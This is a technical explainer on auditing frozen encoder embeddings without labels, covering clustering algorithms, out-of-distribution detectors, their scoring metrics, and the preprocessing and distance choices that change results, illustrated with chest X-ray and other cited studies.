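# Auditing learned embeddings with clustering and out-of-distribution detection, without labels or retraining

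## What an embedding audit is and where labels enter

Many machine-learning models first convert each input, such as an X-ray, a sentence or a web request, into a fixed-length list of numbers. This list is the input's embedding, and the model, or part of a model, that computes it is the encoder. An embedding audit examines a collection of these vectors to find out how the encoder has arranged its inputs, using two techniques. Clustering sorts the vectors into groups whose members lie close together. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection measures how far a new vector lies from familiar ones, to flag inputs drawn from a different source. Both techniques work on vectors the encoder has already produced, so neither requires retraining. It is harder to say whether they also work without labels, because labels can enter before, during and after the calculation.

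### A hospital's chest X-rays

RAD-DINO is an image encoder trained on about 880,000 chest X-rays. Given a new X-ray, it outputs 768 numbers. A hospital that adopts it will often keep it frozen, meaning staff run scans through the encoder without changing its 87 million weights. They store the 768 numbers for each scan and build their own tools that use them.

A common tool of this kind is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained with labels on frozen embeddings. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, trained probes on RAD-DINO and several other encoders. They first rescaled every coordinate to the same mean and spread, then fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that, for example, the heart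 is enlarged. They tested the fitted probe on held-out X-rays.

A probe needs labels, and it may need many. In *QureRadEmbed* (2026), probes on a frozen encoder for radiology reports reached a macro-F1 of 0.481 with 100 labelled reports, 0.792 with 1,000 and 0.861 with the full training set. (Macro-F1 is the average across categories of F1, which balances missed findings against false alarms. A perfect score is 1.) Much of the audit's appeal is that a hospital with few labels can still cluster its embeddings and measure distances between them.

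The reference set is the collection of familiar embeddings against which the auditor compares new ones. Ideally it would hold the embeddings of everything the encoder saw in training, but users often cannot obtain or store these. *SHRUG-FM* (2025), a study of encoders for satellite data, addresses this by clustering the training embeddings and distributing only a set of representative points. Our hospital could instead use its own scans from last year, but "unfamiliar" would then mean unlike those scans rather than rare in the encoder's training data.

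Using the embeddings and a reference set, the auditor checks whether the embeddings form meaningful groups, such as scans with fluid around the lungs, and whether unfamiliar inputs lie away from familiar ones.

Researchers call unfamiliar inputs near-OOD if they resemble the reference data and far-OOD if they do not. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of medical benchmarks for OOD detection, starts from brain MRI scans of healthy people and Alzheimer's patients. Its near-OOD sets contain brain scans with stroke lesions or large tumours, and its far-OOD sets contain scans of the heart and the abdomen. The boundary is partly a matter of judgement. The paperaccordingly counts CT scans of the same patients as near-OOD, although the diagnoses are unchanged, because a classifier trained on MRI could not be expected to handle them. It puts MRI scans from a different scanner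 in a separate "covariate-shifted" category, though a looser usage would call these near-OOD too.

### Why test accuracy answers neither question

A classifier can be accurate on embeddings that are badly grouped. A linear probe for a single diagnosis learns one weighted combination of the coordinates that separates the classes. If most of the variation between embeddings comes from the hospital of origin and only a little from the diagnosis, the probe may still predict the diagnosis accurately. Clustering uses distances over all the coordinates, so it will tend to group the embeddings by hospital.

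*InfoTaxa* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on photographs of insects from 4,363 species. A probe trained on the frozen embeddings (a small neural network, not a linear classifier) narrowed each specimen down to the equivalent of about 4.5 equally likely species. Knowing only the specimen's cluster, computed from the same embeddings, left about 105. Measured in bits, the clusters kept 53% of the information about species that the probe extracted from the embeddings.

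De Jong and colleagues found in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) that embeddings of pathology slides clustered by medical centre more strongly than by tissue or cancer type. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which reviews their results, the centre could be predicted from the embeddings with 93–99% accuracy for nine of ten encoders, and misclassified slides tended to be confused with others from the same centre. The medical centre is a nuisance factor here, meaning a property that shapes the embeddings but is irrelevant to the task. If one centre sends mostly cancer cases, the centre also becomes a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the available data but not in general. Using the shortcut would raise a model's score on a test set from the same centres.

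An ordinary test set contains no unfamiliar inputs, since it comes from the same source as the training data. Gutbrod and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise surgical instruments in videos of human gallbladder operations, and it reached an F1 of about 80% on familiar test frames. When it labelled one of these frames "grasper", its mean confidence was 79%. On frames from robotic kidney operations on pigs, which showed different instruments, its mean confidence in that label rose to 94%. The embeddings of these unfamiliar frames lay mostly near those of the graspers, so the embeddings did not separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, and the test score gave no sign of this.

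Neither accuracy nor the audit is likely to reveal image features that the embeddings don't capture. Using RAD-DINO's embeddings of a large public X-ray collection, Muthyala and colleagues could detect an enlarged heart with an AUC of 0.900. AUC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. They then inserted marks a few pixels across into half of the images and trained probes to tell marked images from clean ones. The probes on RAD-DINO scored between 0.500 and 0.505. A network that they retrained for the task scored at least 0.97, so the marks were detectable in the pixels. If a probe trained with labels cannot find a signal in the embeddings, clustering them without labels is unlikely to do better.

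### The audit–measure–improve cycle

Clustering and OOD detection are established techniques with separate literatures. In *Rigorous Evaluation*, his doctoral dissertation at Wrocław University of Science and Technology, Gniewkowski (2025) combines them in a repeated cycle he calls audit–measure–improve. The developer finds out what evidence a model relies on, quantifies the weakness, makes a small, targeted repair, such as light fine-tuning, and then measures again. For instance, a hospital that found its scans clustering by scanner would measure the strength of the effect, adjust the encoder, and check whether the clusters had changed.

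The dissertation is not quite consistent about where clustering and OOD detection belong. Its theory chapter places them in the audit stage, as lightweight diagnostics that need only the embeddings. In its case study on detecting malicious web traffic, the audit consists of explanation methods that show which parts of a request drove the classifier's decision. Clustering and OOD detection come afterwards, as measurement.

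Whether the checks need labels depends partly on whether they are used as an audit or as measurement. An audit is meant to give an early warning, and the person running it may have no labels. For measurement, the person already suspects a problem and wants a number to compare before and after a repair, and the usual numbers are computed from labels. Gniewkowski's theory chapter describes the checks as applicable "without access to task labels at inference time". That is correct, but labels can also enter at other points.

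### Four points at which labels can enter

An encoder may have learned from labels before the audit. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues call clustering label-free when it is fitted without target labels, but the term does not imply that the encoder was trained without supervision. The training catalogue of their main encoder, BioCLIP 2, included the evaluation specimens, so its groups are a poor guide to how it would treat new insects. An encoder without explicit taxonomic labels from that dataset showed a similar pattern, so this exposure does not fully explain the pattern. Labels can also enter through the choice of training data. Gniewkowski's encoder learned from web requests without labels, but for two of his four datasets he left the attacks out of the training portion, which required knowing which requests were attacks.

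Two detectors with nearly the same name can differ in whether they need labels to run. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from a centre, adjusting for how widely the data spread in each direction. The class-conditional version computes one centre per class, so it needs a class label for every item in the reference set. The global version uses a single centre and needs no labels. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) used the global version for that reason in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*.

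Labels can enter when a detector's settings are tuned. Besides the global Mahalanobis distance, Barkley and colleagues tested their own detector, ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion model on the embeddings. They chose its noise setting by trying to separate pictures of house numbers from pictures of faces, then kept that setting for every other experiment. They used no class labels, but they did know which pictures were supposed to be unfamiliar. Gutbrod and colleagues went further and tuned their detectors on validation images from the same near-OOD datasets that supplied the test images. A hospital cannot do this for a kind of scan it has not yet seen, so their results may be somewhat optimistic for such scans.

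**Scoring the result.** Labels used only for scoring do not change the clusters or distances, but a user without labels cannot compute the published metric on their own data.

The table compares four procedures on these points. MDSEns, the best detector in *OpenMIBOOD*, combines class-conditional Mahalanobis distances from several layers of a classifier.

| Procedure | Training the encoder | Running the method | Tuning the settings | Scoring the result |
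|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering of BioCLIP 2 embeddings, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues | Evaluation specimens in the training catalogue | No labels | Labels not ruled out by the definition | Names of species, families and so on |
| ReSCOPED on DINO image encoders, Barkley and colleagues | No labels | No labels | One pair of datasets, known to be familiar and unfamiliar | Known origin of each input |
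| MDSEns, Gutbrod and colleagues | Class labels | Class labels | Known OOD images | Known origin of each input |
| k-means clustering, Gniewkowski | Attacks filtered out for two datasets | No labels | Number of clusters with the best agreement with class labels | Class labels |

### Scores with and without ground truth

Some scores, such as distance to the reference set, need only the embeddings. The silhouette compares how close each point is to its own cluster and to the nearest other cluster, and it is label-free only if a clustering algorithm assigns the clusters. *Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (2025), a study of encoders for network traffic, used the task labels as the clusters, so its silhouette scores were useful but required labels. Seven of the eight scores were negative, meaning that the traffic did not group by label.

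The adjusted Rand index (ARI) and adjusted mutual information (AMI) compare clusters with known classes, so they need a class label for each input that they cover. ARI works on pairs. It counts how often the clustering and the labels agree on whether two inputs belong together. AMI starts from the amount of information that an input's cluster gives about its class. Both then correct for chance in the same way:

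adjusted score = (observed − expected by chance) / (maximum − expected by chance)

The correction matters because many small clusters can match the labels well by chance. *Adjustment for chance in clustering performance evaluation*, a demonstration in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, randomly assigns 1,000 items to between 2 and 100 clusters and compares the clusters with ten arbitrary classes. ARI and AMI stay near 0, while uncorrected scores rise as the number of clusters grows.

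AMI and ARI do not depend on how the clusters are named. If four items carry the labels 0, 0, 1, 1 and the clustering calls them 1, 1, 0, 0, scikit-learn's `adjusted_mutual_info_score` returns 1.0. Suppose 100 scans, half of them with pneumonia, are divided into two clusters. If the clusters match the diagnosis except for one misplaced scan, AMI is 0.93 and ARI is 0.96. If each cluster instead contains 25 scans with pneumonia and 25 without, AMI is −0.007 and ARI is −0.01, both practically 0. But if those two evenly mixed clusters correspond exactly to two hospitals, the same clustering scores 1 against the hospital. A low AMI therefore means that the clusters do not follow the labels chosen for the comparison, though they may follow something else perfectly.

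AMI can be negative, although Gniewkowski gives its range as 0 to 1, and in tiny samples it can fall well below zero. For example, if four scans, two per diagnosis, are split into two clusters that each contain one scan from each diagnosis, AMI is −0.5.

Evaluating an OOD detector requires a different kind of ground truth: which test inputs came from the familiar source. It doesn't require diagnoses. Researchers have this information in a benchmark because they assembled the datasets themselves, but a hospital may not have it for its daily intake.

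AUROC is the AUC described above, applied to unfamiliarity. It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random in-distribution one. Suppose two familiar scans lie at distances 1 and 4 from the reference set and two unfamiliar scans at distances 2 and 3. The unfamiliar scan is farther away in two of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. If the unfamiliar scans were at distances 5 and 6, the AUROC would be 1.

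AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a working detector has to use one. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. If a detector accepts 95 of 100 familiar scans and 60 of 200 unfamiliar ones, its FPR95 is 30%. A detector can look tolerable by AUROC and much worse by FPR95. In *OpenMIBOOD*, a detector based on the distance to the nearest neighbours averaged an AUROC of 0.72 and an FPR95 of 63% on near-OOD images.

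## Preparing the embeddings and choosing a distance

Before clustering, an auditor has to decide which vectors to take from the encoder, how to rescale them and how to measure the distance between them. Software often has defaults for these choices, but each choice can change which inputs count as neighbours.

### Layer and pooling

An encoder processes its input in layers, and any layer's output can serve as the embedding. Most users take the last one. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, compared all the layers of several language models on 32 text tasks. On nearly every task an intermediate layer beat the last, by 2% to 16% on average. They suggest the last layers become too specialised in the training task, such as predicting the next word. In four image encoders trained on other tasks, including DINOv2, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer.

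However, the training task is only a rough guide. Meta trained an image encoder to match pictures with text, and *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that the encoder's best embeddings lie in intermediate layers. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) found that the best choice of layers also varied with the diversity of the training data. RAD-DINO's developers used the DINOv2 method, so our hospital could reasonably start with the last layer and try a middle one as a check. If the hospital picks the layer that scores best on a labelled task, the audit's settings will depend on labels.

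Most current encoders are transformers, which output one vector per image patch or per token (a word or part of a word). Pooling reduces these vectors to a single embedding. Average pooling takes their mean, max pooling takes the largest value of each coordinate, and single-token pooling keeps one vector, usually that of the last token or a special summary token.

With average pooling, a lesion that occupies three of 256 patches directly affects about 1% of the vectors in the average, while the scanner's contrast affects all of them. Averaging may therefore favour nuisance factors over small findings. *Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a small change to the input moves the embedding by more than a given amount. Other things being equal, the bound is 16 times lower for the average of 256 vectors than for a single token. Max pooling preserves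 strong local signals better but is more sensitive to outliers (*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, 2026). In a language model that reads from left to right, the last token can be used because it is the only one with access to the whole text.

*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on three language models, using linear probes to detect 17 properties of a passage, such as hedging or an academic tone. The best rule had a mean AUC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. The gap was larger for moderately difficult properties, at 0.04 to 0.11. Plain averaging was among the better rules on all three models. These results come from probes trained with labels, and pooling may affect clusters differently.

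### Why the scale of each direction matters

Suppose each embedding has two coordinates. The first depends on the class and is centered at +1 for scans with pneumonia and −1 for scans without it. The second depends on the hospital, a nuisance factor, and is centered at +10 for one hospital and −10 for the other. Each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.1 around its center, and all four combinations of class and hospital are equally common.

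K-means clustering places a chosen number of centres to minimise the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. With two clusters, splitting the scans by hospital gives an average of 1.02 and splitting them by class gives 100.02, so k-means splits them by hospital. Dividing the second coordinate by 100 puts the hospitals at ±0.1. Splitting by hospital then gives 1.01 and splitting by class gives 0.02, so k-means splits the same scans by class.

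A linear probe for pneumonia is equally accurate both times, since it needs only the sign of the first coordinate. If a probe also gave some weight to the second coordinate, multiplying that weight by 100 would produce exactly the same output. This assumes an unregularised probe, which has no penalty on large weights. With a penalty, the probe tends to favour directions in which the data spread widely, because they need smaller weights, as Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*.

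Dividing one axis by 100 is an example of an invertible linear map: it multiplies every embedding *h* by a matrix *D* whose effect another matrix, *D*⁻¹, can undo. If a probe with weights *W* computes *Wh*, then a probe with weights *WD*⁻¹ gives the same output on the new embeddings:

(*WD*⁻¹)(*Dh*) = *Wh*

The map therefore preserves all linearly readable information, but it generally changes Euclidean distances. Rotating or shifting the whole dataset leaves distances unchanged, and scaling all directions equally multiplies them by the same factor, but most invertible maps change both distances and angles, as the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) explains.

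The Mahalanobis distance adjusts for spread, so it does not change as long as the auditor re-estimates the covariance (the spread in each direction and the correlations between coordinates) after applying the map. In the example, the two classes are about 2 units apart by this measure before and after the rescaling, and so are the two hospitals.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied an invertible map to the embeddings of a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and applied the inverse to the next layer's weights. The predictions stayed the same, but the lists of ten nearest neighbours changed. The mean Jaccard overlap between the old and new lists (the number of neighbours on both divided by the number on either) was 0.72, which corresponds to replacing one or two neighbours in ten.

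*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) gives conditions under which training determines a model's embeddings only up to an invertible linear map. This matters even though an encoder comes with one particular set of coordinates, because under those conditions the same input could have different neighbours in two equally good models.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) object in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that training is sensitive to scale. Networks that start from different random weights develop similar high-variance directions, so they also produce similar Euclidean distances between inputs. This is a good reason not to treat an encoder's scale as arbitrary, but the dominant direction may still be irrelevant to the auditor's task. For example, the hospital could dominate the embeddings in every training run.

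### Centring, unit length and whitening

Centring subtracts the mean embedding from every vector. It leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, so on its own it does not affect k-means. But it does change cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *The False Resonance* (2026) reports that in emotion2vec, an encoder for emotion in speech, randomly paired recordings had similarities of 0.92 to 0.98. Similar and dissimilar recordings were hard to tell apart because the embeddings shared a large common component, which centring removes.

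*Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) reports the same problem in text encoders. For unit-length embeddings, the average cosine similarity of two random inputs equals the squared length of the mean vector. One encoder had a mean of length 0.85, so two unrelated sentences would have a similarity of about 0.72 on average. Removing the component along the mean and rescaling to unit length clearly improved classification for 29 of 38 encoders and clearly harmed none. The gains were below one percentage point in the five encoders examined more closely, and the selection deliberately favoured encoders with a large mean.

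Scaling to unit length divides each vector by its own length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). This makes sense if the encoder's training compared only directions, because length then had no intended meaning. Otherwise, scaling may discard useful information, and it can affect OOD detectors considerably. Vectors that are centred after scaling no longer have unit length, so the order of the two steps matters.

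Whitening centres the data, rotates them to remove correlations between coordinates, and divides each new coordinate by its standard deviation. All directions then have the same variance. Standardisation only rescales the original coordinates, which leaves their correlations in place.

Whitening can help when a shortcut dominates the embeddings. Holstege and colleagues simulated data much like the two-axis example, except that the large-scale feature matched the label in 90% of the training data. An ordinary probe relied heavily on this shortcut. On test data where the shortcut no longer predicted the label, whitening made the probe almost perfectly accurate, as long as there were fewer noise coordinates than training inputs.

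Whitening mostly makes results worse on real text embeddings. Ren and colleagues tested five encoders, and whitening lowered the average score of each by 0.6 to 5.2 points. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) found that it lowered classification accuracy for all eight models on all seven datasets, although it improved performance on similarity tasks for some models. Whitening probably hurts because it stretches directions that contain little except noise and shrinks dominant directions that may be meaningful.

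Without labels, an auditor cannot tell whether a dominant direction is meaningful or a nuisance. Whitening does not resolve this, since in the two-axis example it makes the splits by hospital and by class almost equally good for k-means (1.00 and 1.01). It is more useful as a second analysis. If the clusters change after whitening, the original ones were probably due to a few high-variance directions.

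### Euclidean or cosine distance

For unit-length vectors, cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) is half the squared Euclidean distance, so both give the same nearest neighbours. For other vectors the two distances can disagree, and there is some doubt about whether cosine similarity is meaningful at all.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies matrix factorisation, a linear method used in recommender systems. It learns an embedding for each user and each item, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their embeddings (multiply matching coordinates, then add). For a user at (2, 1) and two items at (1, 1) and (1, −1), the predictions are 3 and 1, and the cosine similarity of the items is 0. Multiplying the user's second coordinate by 10 and dividing the items' second coordinates by 10 leaves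 the predictions unchanged but raises the items' similarity to 0.98.

Under one common training objective, all such rescalings are equally good solutions, so the cosine similarities are arbitrary. In an extreme case, one rescaling gives every pair of different items a similarity of 0. Another objective, which penalises the user and item embeddings separately, gives unique similarities, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether these are the best ones. Their proof covers only linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar problems. They recommend training with cosine similarity or normalising the data before or during training.

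Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics but attributes the problem to the training objective. If training keeps the embeddings at unit length, as it does for many image and sentence encoders, the arbitrary rescaling is not possible. Normalising only after training does not help, because the rescaling has already changed the vectors' directions. An auditor should therefore find out how the encoder was trained before using cosine similarity.

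It also helps to check whether a few coordinates dominate the variance of the embeddings. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders, using labelled sentence pairs. In ten encoders, the variance was well spread across coordinates, and no alternative improved on cosine by a useful margin. In the other nine, a few coordinates dominated, and a measure that compares the rank order of the coordinates raised the correlation with the labels by 0.053 on average. One of the nine was E5-Mistral, which had been trained with cosine similarity, so such training does not guarantee that the variance will be well spread.

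Parupudi's diagnostic is the share of total variance that falls on the most variable coordinate, which can be computed without labels. He counts an encoder as dominated if this share exceeds 1%. With 768 equally variable coordinates, the share would be 0.13%. The 1% threshold comes from text encoders and may not suit images.

### Sample size and the reference set

Whitening and Mahalanobis distance both require an estimate of the covariance. For 768 coordinates, this means estimating 295,296 variances and covariances. If our hospital has only 500 scans, whitening will normally put every pair exactly the same distance apart, about 31.6, whatever the scans show, so no clusters can remain. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that a similarity measure unaffected by invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between sets of embeddings when each set has at least as many independent coordinates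 as inputs.

Larger samples reduce the problem gradually. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) considers 5,000 random points in 768 dimensions, whitened with their own covariance. Their lengths have a standard deviation of 0.649 instead of the correct 0.707. Holstege and colleagues use shrinkage, which makes the estimated variances less extreme. Another option is to keep only the highest-variance directions, but this can lose a weak signal.

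The reference set should cover whatever the hospital regards as routine, including all its usual scanners, wards and patient groups. Ordinary night-time scans may look unfamiliar if the set contains only daytime scans from one machine, and new faulty scans may look normal if it already contains many faulty ones. Several scans of one patient will probably be each other's nearest neighbours, which makes the embeddings look better organised than they are.

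For OOD detection, the hospital should calculate the mean and covariance from the reference set and apply them unchanged to new scans. If a new scanner adds the same vector to every embedding, centring the new scans on their own mean removes the shift that staff want to detect.

### Distances and neighbours in high dimensions

In high dimensions, distances between random points become nearly equal, an effect called concentration of distances. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates it with points from a standard normal distribution. The typical distance between two points grows from about 2.3 in 3 dimensions to about 25 in 300, while the standard deviation stays at about 1. In 300 dimensions, no pair in the sample was closer than 20. When distances are this similar, a little noise can change which point is a given point's nearest neighbour.

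A related effect is hubness, in which a few points are neighbours of very many others. When all distances are similar, a point slightly closer to the centre of the data is slightly closer to almost every other point. It therefore appears on many neighbour lists, though its input may not resemble theirs.

Real embeddings are more structured than random points, but they also have hubs. *GICDM* (2026) measured hubness in several image encoders and found that DINOv2 was the least affected. Even with DINOv2, on a large set of everyday photographs, the most frequent 1% of images appeared on lists of five nearest neighbours more than four times as often as the average image, and 10% of images appeared on no list. Without hubness, the top 1% would appear slightly more than twice as often as the average image, and fewer than 1% of images would appear on no list.

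Hubs can mislead an auditor who inspects neighbours to find out what a cluster has in common, because the same few scans will keep turning up. The auditor can check for hubs by counting how often each reference scan appears on the others' neighbour lists and looking at the most frequent ones.

### Why a two-dimensional plot is not evidence of clusters

Auditors often reduce embeddings to two dimensions and look for groups. All the common methods lose information, but they lose different things.

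Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the data and keeps the directions with the most variance. It is linear and cannot increase the distance between two points, so a clear gap in a PCA plot reflects a real gap in the embeddings. But groups that overlap in the plot may be separate in the directions that PCA discarded. In the two-axis example, the first principal component retains 99% of the variance but no information about the class.

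t-SNE and UMAP try to keep close neighbours close together. They can display curved structures that PCA would flatten, but the sizes of groups and the distances between them are unreliable. UMAP can also be a useful step before clustering, though that is a separate question from whether its plots prove anything.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) shows that a t-SNE plot reveals neither how distinct the clusters are nor how extreme the outliers are. One reason is that adding the same number to all squared distances leaves the plot unchanged. Suppose the squared distance is 1 within groups and 4 between them, so points in different groups are twice as far apart as points in the same group. Adding 1,000 to both squared distances gives distances of 31.64 and 31.69. The groups have practically disappeared, but t-SNE can still produce the same plot with clear clusters. In experiments,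 adding a few carefully chosen points also hid real clusters, and large numbers of outliers blended into existing clusters. The proofs do not cover UMAP, but UMAP can also change how large the gaps between clusters appear.

Groups in a plot are a hypothesis to test on the original embeddings. A useful control is to generate random data with the same mean and covariance as the embeddings and run it through the same steps. If the random data produces similar groups, the plot is not evidence of clusters beyond what the covariance explains.

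### Settings to record and vary

An audit should record the following settings and repeat the analysis with some of the alternatives. A cluster that appears under only one combination of settings is weak evidence of how the encoder organises its inputs, but the change that removes it may show which directions produced it.

| Setting | What to record | Alternatives to try |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Encoder version and layer number | Last layer, a middle layer |
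| Pooling | Rule, and the tokens or patches included | Average, max, summary token |
| Centring | Source of the mean | With and without |
| Vector length | Original or unit length, and order of operations | Both |
| Rescaling | Covariance estimate and any shrinkage | None, standardisation, whitening |
| Distance | Formula, and share of variance on the top coordinate | Euclidean, cosine, rank-based |
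| Neighbours | Number per list, and frequency of the largest hubs | Shorter and longer lists |
| Reference set | Size, dates, scanners, patients and exclusions | Random halves, one hospital or scanner left out |
| Projection | Method, dimensions, settings and random seed | No projection, PCA, several seeds |
| Labels | Every setting chosen with their help | The same setting chosen without them |

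## Clustering the embeddings and scoring the clusters without labels

Once the auditor has chosen a layer, a scaling and a distance, a clustering algorithm can divide the embeddings into groups. Most algorithms return groups whether or not the data contain any, so the auditor also needs to judge the result. Without labels, the auditor can judge it only by the clusters' geometry and stability.

### How the algorithms work

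Suppose five embeddings each have one coordinate, with values 1, 2, 9, 10 and 100. Most people would see two pairs and an outlier.

K-means starts with a chosen number of centres, k. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats these two steps until no point changes cluster. If we leave out the outlier and start with centres at 1 and 2, the points 2, 9 and 10 go to the centre at 2, which then moves to their mean, 7. The point at 2 is now closer to the centre at 1, so it changes cluster, and the centres settle at 1.5 and 9.5. No step can increase the average squared distance to the centres, but the algorithm may not find the best solution. Auditors therefore usually run it from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest average.

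K-means assigns every point to a cluster, even an outlier. With the outlier included and k = 2, the best solution puts 100 in its own cluster and the other four points together, so a single odd scan can hide a real division. In a larger dataset, an outlier more often joins an ordinary cluster and pulls that cluster's centre away from the other members.

Agglomerative clustering starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The linkage rule defines "closest". In the example, the pairs {1, 2} and {9, 10} are 7 apart by single linkage (the nearest members), 9 by complete linkage (the farthest members) and 8 by average linkage. Ward linkage merges the two clusters whose union least increases the total squared distance between points and their cluster means, so it favours compact clusters, as k-means does. Merging stops at a chosen number of clusters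 or a chosen distance. The outlier stays alone until the last merge, so stopping at three clusters gives the two pairs and the outlier. Stopping at two gives the same poor result as k-means.

DBSCAN looks for dense regions. The auditor chooses a radius and a minimum number of points. A point with at least that many points within the radius, counting itself, is a core point. DBSCAN links core points within the radius of each other into clusters, adds any other points within the radius of a core point, and marks the rest as noise. With a radius of 1.5 and a minimum of two points, it finds both pairs and marks 100 as noise.

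The radius is hard to set for embeddings because distances between points in high dimensions tend to be similar. In the earlier example of random points in 300 dimensions, every point would be noise at a radius of 19, and almost all would be in one cluster at a radius of 30. A single radius also suits only one density, so a radius that finds a tight group of scans may leave the scans in a looser group as noise.

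HDBSCAN clusters points without a preset radius. It first finds each point's distance to its *m*-th nearest neighbour, which is large in sparse regions. It then sets the distance between two points to the largest of their actual distance and their two neighbour distances, which pushes isolated points away from everything else. Using these adjusted distances, it links all the points in a tree with the smallest total length, then removes the links one by one, starting with the longest. If a removal splits off fewer points than the minimum cluster size, those points drop out of the cluster instead of forming a new one. Finally, HDBSCAN keeps the clusters that persist over the widest range of densities and treats the remaining points as noise.

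| Algorithm | Main settings | Main cost for *n* points |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | Number of clusters, number of starts | *n* × *k* distances per round |
| Agglomerative | Linkage, and number of clusters or stopping distance | About *n*²/2 distances, usually held in memory |
| DBSCAN | Radius, minimum number of points | Up to *n*² distances, but little memory |
| HDBSCAN | Minimum cluster size, *m* | Up to *n*² distances, but little memory |

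Agglomerative clustering of 50,000 scans needs about 1.25 billion pairwise distances, which take up 10 gigabytes at 8 bytes each. In *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2026) allowed 20 gigabytes of memory for agglomerative clustering on a set of this size, and 4 for k-means and HDBSCAN. For 100,000 images, they allowed 72 gigabytes for agglomerative clustering and 6 for the other two. A hospital with a very large archive can cluster a random sample or use k-means.

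### The silhouette

The silhouette, introduced earlier, has a simple formula. Let *a* be a scan's mean distance to the other scans in its own cluster, and *b* its mean distance to the scans in the nearest other cluster. Then

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

If *a* = 2 and *b* = 5, then *s* = 3/5 = 0.6. If *a* = 5 and *b* = 2, then *s* = −0.6, and the scan would fit better in the neighbouring cluster. A value near 0 means the scan lies between two clusters. The silhouette of a clustering is the average of *s* over all points.

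A long or curved cluster scores poorly even when a wide gap surrounds it, because *a* is an average over the whole cluster and the cluster's ends are far apart. *b* depends only on the nearest other cluster, so the arrangement of the remaining clusters does not affect the score.

### Choosing the number of clusters

The average squared distance in k-means cannot be used directly to choose k, because it keeps falling as k grows and reaches zero when every scan has its own centre. Algorithms that set the number of clusters automatically can produce very different numbers. In *Zero-shot Clustering of Embeddings with Self-Supervised Learnt Encoders*, an earlier and smaller version of their study, Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2023) clustered one encoder's embeddings of the ten handwritten digits. Agglomerative clustering with a stopping distance found 16 clusters, HDBSCAN found 81, and affinity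 propagation, which selects representative points through repeated comparisons, found 401.

To choose the number of clusters, the auditor can run k-means for a range of *k* and keep the value with the highest average silhouette. *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking* (Rautenstrauch and Ohler, 2025) illustrates this with simulated data containing three groups. The silhouettes for two, three and four clusters are 0.72, 0.78 and 0.62, so the method correctly selects three. But the silhouette is undefined for a single cluster, because computing *b* requires another cluster, so the method always selects at least two.

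An artificial split can score well. Points drawn from a one-dimensional normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 form a single group, but k-means with k = 2 splits them at the mean and reduces the average squared distance to the nearest cluster center from 1 to 0.36. A point at 1 is on average 0.54 from the points in its own half and 1.80 from those in the other half, so its silhouette is 0.70. The average silhouette over the whole distribution is about 0.55. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.5 is a sign of reasonable structure.

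The effect is much weaker for a cloud that is equally wide in every direction. In 768 dimensions, cutting a very large sample in half gives a silhouette of only about 0.001, because the other 767 coordinates contribute equally to *a* and *b*. Embeddings lie between these extremes. A few directions often account for much of the variance, and many auditors reduce the number of dimensions before clustering, so an artificial split can still get a fairly high score.

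**By stability.** If the clusters are real, a different sample from the same source should produce similar ones. The hospital can randomly split its scans into two halves, keeping each patient's scans together, and run k-means on each half. It then assigns every scan to the nearest centre from each run and compares the two sets of assignments with ARI. This doesn't require diagnoses, because ARI can compare two clusterings as well as compare a clustering with labels. The hospital would repeat this for many random splits and several values of k, and prefer a k with consistently high agreement.

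Stability exposes only some artificial splits. In a perfectly round two-dimensional cloud, the direction of the cut is random, and the ARI between two independent cuts averages about 0.33. If the cloud is clearly longer in one direction, k-means cuts across that direction almost every time, and ARI approaches 1 even though there is still only one group. Clusters due to a nuisance factor, such as the hospital of origin, will also be stable. Low stability is therefore a better reason to reject a clustering than high stability is to accept one.

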